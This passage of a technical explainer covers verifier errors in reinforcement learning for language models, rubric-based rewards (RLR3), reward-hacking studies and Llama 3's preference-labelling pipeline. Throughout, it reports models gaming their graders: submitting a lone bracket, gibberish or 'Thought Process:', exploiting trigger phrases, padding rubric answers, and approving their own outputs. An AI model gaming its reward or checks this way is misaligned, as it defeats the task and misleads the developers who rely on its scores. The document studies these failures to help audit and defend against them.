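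The reference verdicts may contain errors too. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6 percent. On PRBench, responses grew almost to the 5,000-token limit, and between 35 and 96 percent of them were cut off by the end of training. The researchers ran no dedicated test for reward hacking and could not say whether the extra length was useful or only raised the judges' scores.

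### When the model can find the error

The formula assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts any response containing a certain phrase, and otherwise behaves as in the worked case. If a share $q$ of rollouts contains the phrase, the expected reward is

$$(1-q)(0.1+0.8p)+q$$

On a prompt with $p=0.5$, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, while a response containing the phrase always earns 1. The reward rises with $q$ at every value of $p$, so training pushes the model to use the phrase in every response, whether or not the answer is correct. The incentive is strongest on hard prompts, because an honest attempt earns only 0.14 at $p=0.05$. Yet when training begins, the phrase might occur in only one rollout in a thousand, so it would barely affect the measured error rate.

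Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic in which accuracy was 85.6 percent with a clean verifier but fell to 0.6 percent when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python". When the verifier accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little reward. In another study, which used an LLM judge that such openings could fool, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

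A systematic false positive does less harm if the model can't learn to produce it. In one study covered by the survey, tests for Python problems that let some wrong programs pass raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on other problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

The coding study found what may be a natural case of exploitation. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of right answers, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. They ran each judge only once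 and did not identify a particular exploit.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to random flips for a related reason. Verifiers in practice are usually deterministic rules, which make the same mistake whenever the same response comes up, so their errors never average out. The clearest example is a wrong reference answer, which makes the verifier reject every right response to the prompt and accept one particular wrong answer, so $J$ for that prompt is below zero. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang replaced 10 percent of the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and when they replaced all of them, it fell by 9.8 points.

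### The errors that mathematics verifiers make

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics, but they reject many right ones, even though mathematics should be the easiest subject to verify. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected two responses to each problem. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were right, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a separate set of 1,000 examples. On responses from a strong reasoning model, more than 99 percent of the answers that the checkers accepted were right. However, the checkers accepted only 86 percent of right answers on average, and 78 percent on the most difficult set.

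If half of the responses are right, these averages imply a TPR of 0.86, an FPR of about 0.01 and a $J$ of 0.85. That is better than the worked case, but the checker's accuracy may vary widely between prompts. It might miss 14 percent of the right answers to every prompt, or it might work perfectly on 86 percent of prompts and reject every right answer to the rest. In the second case, $J$ is zero on the failing prompts, and no number of extra rollouts will help with them. Real checkers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since many of their failures depend on the form of the reference answer.

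A verifier's configuration can greatly affect its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four set-ups of common mathematics verifiers checked the same correct rewrites of reference answers and accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. Spaces and punctuation caused most of one set-up's failures. A rule-based checker also produced a rare false positive, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

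A model-based verifier can recognize more forms of an answer, but it tends to accept more wrong answers. The survey reports that, on 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.90. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50.

Huang and colleagues used a rule to check every response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only those that the rule rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 percent with the rule alone, but training took 25.7 percent longer. On general science questions, where the rule recognized only 47 percent of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

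The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. Its recall on the responses that the rule had rejected rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But when they used this verifier to train another model, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's assessment of that model's answers fell. The model being trained had learned to earn rewards by submitting a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. Its best result, 55.6 percent, was hardly better than the result of training with the rule.

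The type of verifier mattered here. Many model-based verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and text in the response can steer that reasoning. Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives only a verdict, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

### Deciding which prompts to keep

If a verifier's errors look random, it is reasonable to keep using it for a type of prompt when $J$ is at least 0.6. Inverting whole groups at that level lowered the coding models' scores only slightly, and the two Gemma judges were near or above it. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the verifier is worth repairing first, for example by having a model reconsider the rule's rejections. Below 0.4, scores in the coding study fell steeply, and a different label is probably the better choice. These limits are rough. Gupta and Joshi cite one mathematics experiment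 in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30 percent, where $J$ is exactly 0.4, while a Qwen model still performed well at 40 percent.

If the model can find and exploit a flaw in a prompt's verifier, the developer has to fix the verifier or remove the prompt, however accurate verification is on average across the collection. A prompt with a wrong reference answer needs a new reference, since a more accurate checker would only match responses to the wrong answer more reliably. If a rule-based verifier rejects every correct form of an answer, a model-based verifier or a person should label that prompt, even when the rule works well on the rest of the collection.

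A small human audit can separate these cases. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar check, in which the developers examined verifiers by hand on a small set of problems and dropped two of the verifiers.

To estimate $J$, people should check samples of both accepted and rejected responses. Let $a$ be the share of all rollouts that the verifier accepts, $u$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and $w$ the share of rejected responses that are right. Then

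$$p=a(1-u)+(1-a)w,\qquad \text{TPR}=\frac{a(1-u)}{p},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{a\,u}{1-p}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 46 percent of rollouts, and people find 4 wrong responses among 100 accepted ones and 10 right responses among 100 rejected ones. The true success rate is then about 0.50, the TPR 0.89, the FPR 0.04 and $J$ 0.85. Samples of 100 leave wide margins of error, but even if the true shares were 10 percent wrong among accepted responses and 17 percent right among rejected ones, $J$ would still be above 0.7. At an illustrative $5 per check, checking all 200 responses would cost $1,000.

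If the errors are random, the same estimates can correct the training signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each score $v$ with $(v-\text{FPR})/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. In the worked case, an acceptance becomes 1.125 and a rejection −0.125, so correct responses average 1 and wrong ones 0. They injected false positives at a rate of 0.1 and false negatives at 0.2 into mathematics training, and the corrected runs performed almost as well as runs with clean rewards. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction doesn't help when wrong reference answers match the model's own mistakes.

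The auditors should also read the errors, since error rates alone don't show whether the errors are random. Ten false negatives with nothing in common suggest noise, but if all ten are answers with units attached, that suggests a gap in the rule. It also helps to add prompts where the model keeps giving the same answer and the verifier keeps rejecting it. In some cases the model will be consistently wrong, but in others the reference answer will be wrong or the verifier won't recognize the format.

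An audit before training will usually miss a rare exploit. If one rollout in a thousand contains a phrase that the verifier always accepts, a sample of 100 accepted responses has about a 20 percent chance of including one. Developers can test for such exploits directly by submitting an empty answer, a lone bracket or "Thought Process:" in place of a solution. Every acceptance is an error, so nobody has to label the results. During training, they can have people or a stronger model recheck a fresh sample of accepted responses at each checkpoint. If rewards are rising while the share of accepted responses that are correct is falling, training should stop until someone finds out why.

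## RLR3: checking part of an answer by program and judging the rest

The pipelines described so far choose a label for a whole prompt, but a program can often check one part of an answer and not another. Suppose someone photographs a bus timetable and asks when the first airport bus after 6 p.m. leaves and how many stops it makes. A program can check the time and the number of stops, but it can't easily check whether the response conveys the footnote about public holidays, because a response could word it in many ways. Using only a verifier would give no credit for the footnote, while having a judge score everything would give up an exact check on the time.

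In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe RLR3, a Huawei system that chooses separately for each part of an answer whether to check it by program or judge it. They tested it on models that answer questions about images.

### Splitting an answer into criteria

RLR3 depends on rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where examiners use it to put their unstated sense of quality into written criteria. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric uses criteria that are each either true or false of the response, such as "The response gives the departure time." Atomic criteria are easy to route because it is usually obvious whether a program could check them.

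Other systems had already split rubrics this way for text. *VerIF* (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check style and content, after finding that each was more accurate on its own set of checks. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) makes the same division. However, code that reads a response directly can check only surface features such as length and keywords, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) acknowledges. RLR3 partly overcomes this limit by first having a language model find the relevant value for the code to check.

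### Choosing a checker for each criterion

Each criterion in RLR3 has a description, a weight from 1 to 3, a reference, a type (essential or additional) and a verifier tag, which is either empty or names one of six programs. These programs compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes drawn around objects, and points in an image.

If a criterion has a tag, a language model called the extractor copies the relevant value from the response. The program then compares that value with the target. The expression verifier accepts 2/3 when the target is 4/6, and the time verifier accepts "6:15 PM" when the target is 18:15. Some programs give partial scores, such as how similar two pieces of text are.

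If a criterion has no tag, the same language model judges the response against a written reference. It gives 1 for full credit, 0.5 for a partly correct or incomplete answer, and 0 for a wrong or missing one.

Several frontier models each propose a rubric for the prompt, and a further step merges these rubrics, keeping only the criteria that most of them include. The models receive only the verifiers that suit the task. When a trustworthy answer is available, they must also confirm that it meets every essential criterion, so that the rubric doesn't penalize a correct response.

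A rubric writer could make the program's check worthless by turning any criterion into a yes/no question. The extractor would answer "true", and the program would confirm that "true" matches "true", so the language model would have made the whole decision. Yu and colleagues therefore require a verifier to check a value taken from the response, such as "18:15", and never a judgment made by the extractor. The judge has to assess criteria such as whether the response correctly describes a man as wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle.

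Even under this restriction, most criteria could be checked by program. In the data used to train the extractor and judge, a rubric had about three criteria on average, and 61 percent of the criteria had a verifier tag.

### Hiding the target and the image

The extractor receives the text of the prompt, the response, the criterion and the verifier tag, but not the target value. If it also received the target "18:15", it might copy that time when the response never gave one. The judge does receive a written reference, because it needs something to compare the response with.

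Neither model sees the image. A model that saw the timetable could work out the departure time itself and then credit a response that only hinted at it. However, without the image, neither model can notice a false statement about it unless the rubric covers that statement. *V-Rubrics* (2026), another system for vision-language models, also withholds the image from its verifier.

One of the researchers' test cases shows the kind of error that extraction prevents. The question was which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer was "Boiler". The response described the "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extractor found no answer to copy, so the program returned 0. A judge gave full credit because it decided that the description matched a boiler's function.

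To measure such errors, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The adversarial ones contained tricks, such as invented jargon or needless mathematics, meant to win credit without the right answer. The table shows false positive rates in percent.

| Set-up | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
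| Both models see the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No verifier programs | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses, accuracy stayed between 94.6 and 95.3 percent in all four set-ups and was highest without the programs. A developer who tested only ordinary responses would see no reason to use the programs. The differences on faulty responses are modest, but a model in training could learn to exploit grading errors on those responses.

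RLR3 still accepted many adversarial responses, and its false positive rate on them was higher for criteria with a verifier (21.4 percent) than for judged ones (13.7 percent). In one attack, the response works through several candidate answers and then selects a wrong one. The program checks only the value it receives, so if the extractor copies the right candidate from the working, the program will accept the response.

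### From separate scores to one reward

Let $s_k$ be the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The reward is

$$R=m\sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $m$ is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. It is also 0 if the response breaks a basic rule, for instance by repeating itself endlessly or mixing languages. This gate stops a response from making up for a wrong answer with extra detail.

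An invented rubric for the timetable shows how the parts fit together.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Checked by | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the departure time | Essential | 3 | Time verifier | 18:15 |
| Gives the number of stops | Essential | 3 | Expression verifier | 4 |
| Mentions the restriction in the footnote | Additional | 2 | LLM judge | No service on public holidays |

Suppose the model produces these four rollouts:

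| Response | Time | Stops | Footnote | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6:15 p.m., four stops. It doesn't run on public holidays." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| "18:15, with 4 stops. It may not run every day." | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| "6:15 p.m., five stops. No buses on public holidays." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| "It leaves in the early evening and stops a few times." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

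After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are about +1.13, +0.86, −1.00 and −1.00. A verifier that checked only the time and the number of stops would have given the first two responses the same advantage, so training would not have favoured the clearer warning. Without the gate, the third response would have scored the group's average, so training would not have discouraged its wrong number of stops.

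Before adding up the scores, RLR3 also stretches them on each criterion within the group. A long transcription may have a similarity score above 0.9 whether it contains one mistake or ten, so the original scores barely separate the responses. If three transcriptions score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91, and all are above a set threshold, the scores become 1, 0.79 and 0.5.

Because the gate uses these stretched scores, it can be very strict. If a prompt has two essential transcriptions and a response falls slightly short of the group's best on both, each transcription counts as only partly correct and the reward is zero, even if both are nearly perfect.

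### Results on images

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open vision-language model, on three public collections of image questions. They compared RLR3 with ordinary RLVR on 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, counting, charts, documents and general questions about images. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 across the benchmarks.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR3 | Gain over RLVR | Benchmarks on which RLR3 did better |
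|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 10 of 15 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 | 9 of 15 |

The best RLR3 model scored 4.7 points higher than the untrained model. Ordinary RLVR on the same data gained 3.9 points, so the rubric system added less than a point. The RLR3 model also did worse than RLVR on six of the benchmarks, including a loss of 3.6 points on DynaMath, a test of mathematical reasoning.

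The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores. RLR3 also adds judged criteria, the gate and the stretched scores to RLVR, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from routing. All the evidence comes from vision-language tasks with one base model, so it doesn't establish that the method would help with text-only prompts.

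### Judging every criterion

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of verifier programs to check responses in training. One model turned each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions, another answered them for each response, and the reward was based on the share of "yes" answers. Every instruction had constraints that a program could check, so the experiment shows what a developer loses by having a model judge such criteria instead.

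The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.9 on IFEval before training, 85.0 after training with the stronger judge, and 88.9 after training with rule-based verifiers. Much of the gap between the judge and the verifiers may be due to the generated checklists. In shorter runs, the same judge led to a score of 84.0 with generated checklists and 86.6 with the true list of constraints, while rule-based verifiers led to 87.2. With the true list, replacing the judge with verifiers added only 0.6 points.

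Soft-SVeRL is a variant in which the model being trained also judges its own responses, so it can raise its reward by answering "yes" more often without improving them. In the first attempt, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. Training the model on labelled verdicts and penalizing suspect approvals prevented this collapse, but the score rose only to 77.0.

### When higher rubric scores mean worse answers

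Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied two ways rubric training can go wrong. In verifier failure, the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

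With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Before training, the same judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria, so its accuracy on the original model's responses was a poor guide to the errors that training would exploit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent in both subjects, with no upward trend.

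The medical model trained with the weak judge still improved on HealthBench at first, but its score peaked at step 200 and it then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger judge kept its gain to the end of training.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, credited loosely related statements, or read claims into a response that it never made, as the judge did in the boiler case. RLR3's extractor should reduce such errors when the criterion asks for a specific value, but it doesn't help with a judged criterion.

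A better judge doesn't fix a badly designed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference models judge responses from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the base model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

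The researchers suggest that the rubrics rewarded additions too freely. Criteria requiring something to be present made up 90.2 percent of the weight, and those checking for errors or unwanted content only 8.6 percent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion for recommending a visit to a healthcare provider, which a stock disclaimer satisfies. The timetable rubric has the same weakness, since a response with the right time, the right number of stops, the footnote and an invented fare would still earn 8.

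The size of the reversal may depend on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked for judgments without a rubric, they stressed false claims and instructed that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate response. No people made these comparisons, and each configuration had only one training run. The link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality is a correlation, so the weights may not have caused the decline.

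*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and tested another explanation for it. Under a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. When the researchers grouped the same rubric criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the drop.

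This result indirectly supports RLR3's gate, which works on the same principle. The reversal did not occur on writing tasks, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

Yu and colleagues didn't test for such a reversal. Their benchmarks score the final answer, so a model could add padding or false detail to its explanation without losing points. The gate can't prevent this, because it acts only on criteria that someone has written.

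Careful writing can remove some faults from a rubric before training. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the person who writes a criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the writer defined the term more precisely.

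This procedure tests the criteria in the rubric but can't reveal what the rubric is missing. To find such gaps, a developer can have people compare whole responses from the trained and base models without showing them the rubric. Someone with the timetable in front of them could spot the invented fare, even though no criterion mentions fares.

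## Llama 3: compare two responses, and edit when both are bad

When Meta trained Llama 3, a family of open models, to use tools such as search engines, it asked annotators to compare two messages or, if both had major problems, to edit one. Editing helps when, for example, two answers about a bus timetable both contain an invented fare, because choosing between them won't produce an answer without one.

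*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this rule and the rest of the pipeline. Meta also used programs to check code, so it used all three kinds of label. The pipeline is now historical, and Meta presented the first model of a newer family in *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026). The rule is still useful to study because it specifies when an annotator should stop comparing and start editing.

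### Why Meta moved from demonstrations to comparisons

Meta trained the previous family, Llama 2, on demonstrations first. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that results improved notably when the team replaced millions of examples from third-party datasets with far fewer but better ones from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompt and the response. The team stopped after 27,540 demonstrations.

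The researchers then read through 180 examples, comparing the human responses with those from the model trained on this data. To their surprise, the model's responses were often about as good. Another human-written response would often have taught the model little, so they moved annotators' effort to comparing responses. Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

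The check covered only 180 examples and the researchers published no scores from it, so people may still have written much better responses to some kinds of prompt. But the team had other reasons for the change. Many of its members had at first preferred demonstrations, because a written response carries more information than a choice between two. They came to see training on comparisons as highly effective for its cost and time. They also found that even proficient annotators wrote very differently from one another, and a model that imitates all of them also learns from their worst responses. People are probably more consistent when they compare responses than when they write them.

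### Four levels of preference and an extra edit

For Llama 3, annotators held conversations with the models and compared two responses at each turn. The responses came from different models, which could differ in their training data and strengths, such as code. The annotator chose one response and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other.

Meta then added an editing step, in which annotators could rewrite the chosen response or have the model revise it based on their feedback. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

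Suppose both responses to the question about the spoons say that metal is colder than wood, but only the chosen one adds that metal conducts heat. The comparison teaches the reward model to favour the mention of conduction, but the false claim about temperature appears in both responses. If an annotator creates a third response by correcting that claim in the chosen one, the correction is the only difference between the two, so the reward model has to learn to favour it.

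Meta seems to have used edits mainly as additional responses to rank. It got SFT targets for the same prompts by rejection sampling, in which the latest model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. The next model then learned to imitate that response. Meta repeated this cycle six times, collecting new comparisons each time.

The developers trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other, and discarded the rest as too similar. Llama 2's results suggest why. Touvron and colleagues had trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the annotators' choices. Guessing would score 50.

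| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

The reward models did little better than chance on the closest pairs. Annotators also agreed less often about these pairs, so many of the labels were probably noise.

Llama 2's developers had kept the close pairs but used the ratings to set a margin $m$ in the reward model's loss:

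$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

Llama 2's developers used a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13 with no margin and 0.31 with an illustrative margin of 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the margin helped less as the data grew, so Llama 3's developers dropped it and used the ratings of preference strength only to decide which pairs to keep.

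This filter works well when both responses are good, since the choice between them hardly matters, but badly when both are poor in similar ways. An annotator may then rate one marginally better, and the filter discards the pair even though the model needs to improve on that prompt.

If the pair survives the filter, it can do harm in the DPO stage. DPO can lower the probability of both responses, as Lambert describes, so Meta added a term that raises the probability of the chosen one:

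$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c)$$

The added term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which is reasonable only if that response is good, not merely the better of two bad ones.

### Editing instead of choosing when the model uses tools

Llama 3 learned to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and scientific questions. The model may need several messages to handle one request, because it has to call a tool, interpret the result and sometimes make further calls. Comparing two complete answers wouldn't show which message had gone wrong, so annotators labelled each message separately.

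At each step, the annotator received two messages written for the same context and recorded a preference, unless both had major problems, in which case the annotator edited one. The model then continued the dialogue from the chosen or edited message. Annotators could not rank or edit tool outputs.

In an invented example, a café owner uploads a file of daily takings and asks which day of the week brings in the most on average. The café opened on only one Sunday, during a street festival. The owner then asks whether the festival will return this year.

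| The model has to | Message A | Message B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the averages | Code that reads a column named "sales", which the file doesn't have | A guess that Saturday is busiest, with no calculation | Edit A so that the code reads the column "takings" |
| Report the result | Sunday, at $1,200 | Sunday, at $1,200, but from a single day; Saturday is the best of the regular days, at $840 | Prefer B |
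| Look up the festival | A search for "street festival" | A search for the festival's name, town and year | Prefer B |
| Report what the search found | Last year's date, given as this year's | A claim that the organizers have cancelled the festival | Edit A to say that the page gives only last year's date |

The dialogue produces two comparisons and two edits. The search returned an old page, which the annotator could not edit. That restriction makes sense because search engines will still return old pages after training, and the model has to learn to report them honestly.

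If the annotator in this example could only compare responses, the choice in the first row would be between broken code and a guess, neither of which is an acceptable target. That choice would also affect the rest of the dialogue, because the broken code would return an error and the guess would leave the model with no figures to report. A model needs some practice in recovering from errors, but a dialogue that starts with a bad message may never reach the harder steps that the developers wanted to label.

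When both responses to a chat prompt were poor, rejection sampling could still find a good one among up to 30 new attempts. Meta's developers tried rejection sampling for tool use but saw no gains on their tests, so they didn't use it. The messages that annotators chose or edited therefore probably mattered more for tool use than for chat.

The number of edits depends on how often the model fails. Suppose each of the two messages at a step has a major problem with probability $q$, independently of the other. Both then have one with probability $q^2$. At $q=0.6$, the annotator has to edit 36 percent of the steps, or about two in a six-step dialogue. Halving $q$ to 0.3 cuts this to a quarter, 9 percent, or about one edit in every two dialogues.

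Before annotators began, Meta fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use so that people would have fewer edits to make. To make these examples, Meta generated prompts that required a tool, had an earlier Llama 3 model write the calls, and ran them. It removed about 30 percent of the single-step examples because the call could not run or the format was wrong. As the model improved, Meta gave annotators harder tasks, moving from single requests to dialogues and then to data analysis over several steps.

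In practice, failures tend to occur together, because a prompt that makes one model fail often makes another fail too. In Llama 2's safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses. Both responses were unsafe in 35 percent of the pairs, so choosing between them could not supply a safe one. Both were safe in 47 percent, and only the preferred one was safe in 18 percent. Overall, 44 percent of the responses were unsafe, so if the failures had been independent, both would have been unsafe in only 19 percent of pairs. Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the real excess over the independent rate was somewhat smaller.

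### Images and long documents

Meta made editing optional in its experiments with images. Annotators compared two responses on a seven-point scale and could then correct inaccuracies in the one they chose. Meta wanted these corrections because small errors matter a great deal in image descriptions, but didn't require them because editing reduced the number of comparisons annotators could complete.

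Suppose, for illustration, that a comparison takes four minutes and an edit takes six more. An annotator would complete 15 prompts an hour without editing, 10 when editing a third of them, and 6 when editing all of them. Meta published no times, though the later onPanda project compared how long edits and rankings take. Meta also didn't say which responses were worth editing, whereas the HelpSteer3 dataset later limited editing to responses of middling quality.

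Editing can increase the volume of data as well as reduce it. For the image SFT data, annotators wrote whole conversations, and Meta gave them drafts from its latest models to correct. This improved both the quantity and quality of the data because annotators no longer had to write from scratch. When annotators compare responses, however, correcting the winner is extra work.

The developers also had a language model make good responses worse by introducing small but meaningful errors, such as a changed object or a mistake in a calculation. The original became the chosen response and the damaged copy the rejected one. Each pair isolates a single error, much as a human correction does, but no annotator has to find it. However, these pairs only train Llama 3 to avoid mistakes that the editing model introduced.

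People labelled almost none of the long documents because the developers judged it largely impractical. An average long-context example in the SFT data contained about 37,400 tokens before the final response. If four tokens make about three words, that is 28,000 words, which would take an annotator nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The Llama 3 developers had earlier Llama 3 models write the labels instead. For question answering, a model read a passage of about 8,000 tokens and wrote a question and an answer. The developers then trained on the pair with the whole document as context. For summaries, a model summarized each part of a document and then summarized the summaries. In both cases, the model that wrote the label never had to process the full document at once. The developers did not publish an error rate for these labels.

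Long-context examples made up only 0.11 percent of the SFT data but about 5 percent of its tokens. In Meta's experiments, a share of about 0.1 percent gave the best balance between short and long tasks. Meta used only short examples for DPO and found that this did not hurt long-context performance, as long as the SFT model already handled long contexts well.

The overall figures show where human judgment went.

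| Type of data | Share of human comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long context | – | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools together make up 13 percent of the comparisons but 36 percent of the SFT examples. This fits the pattern in other pipelines, where developers rely on people less when a program can check the result. Meta gave only percentages, so the table doesn't show how many comparisons annotators made.

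### Programs that check code

The developers said intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's problems with code, but that synthetic data was cheaper and didn't depend on annotators' expertise. The largest Llama 3 model gained nothing from training on its own unverified code, and sometimes got worse. The developers therefore used programs to decide which of its solutions to keep.

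A model first wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of real code, then solved them. A parser and a linter, which find errors without running the program, checked each solution. The model also wrote unit tests, which the developers ran with the solution in an isolated environment. If a solution failed any check, the model received the error messages and tried again. The final SFT data included only dialogues that passed every check, about one million.

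The model got about 20 percent of the solutions wrong at first and then corrected them. A filter without this repair step would have discarded those examples. They also tend to be more useful, since they contain a real mistake by the model, followed by its correction.

Meta acknowledged that code could pass every check and still be wrong. The same model wrote the solution and the tests, so a misunderstanding of the problem could appear in both. After a failed test, the model could change either the code or the test, so it could correct a faulty test but also pass by weakening a good one. Meta did not report how often incorrect code passed.

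Unlike in RLVR, the programs' verdicts only selected texts for the model to imitate, and the failed attempts served as material for a repair.

Running code is a poor test of whether its documentation is clear. For explanations, documentation and debugging, the developers had a model write, for example, an explanation of existing code and then reconstruct the code from the explanation alone. They used Llama 3 to score how faithful each reconstruction was and kept the highest-scoring examples, which produced about 1.2 million more dialogues.

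Many answers to ordinary coding questions mixed prose with code fragments that could not run. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded these answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and the developers at first kept only answers with both points. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hardest prompts. The developers then revised the answers to some of those prompts until they met the standard, and performance recovered.

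That episode is the closest Meta came to testing the idea behind its tool-use rule. In both cases, the model had produced no good enough answer to a prompt, and the developers could either drop the prompt or repair an answer. For code, dropping prompts made the model worse. But Meta didn't publish figures for how much performance fell or recovered. The repaired answers were also code that a model had judged, whereas the tool-use rule covers messages that annotators compared.

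### What Meta left out, and what it kept

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report the share of prompts for which annotators made edits, in chat or in tool use. It doesn't define a "major problem", so two annotators could have applied the rule quite differently. It also doesn't say whether an edited tool message counted as preferred to the original, as in chat, or served only as a target.

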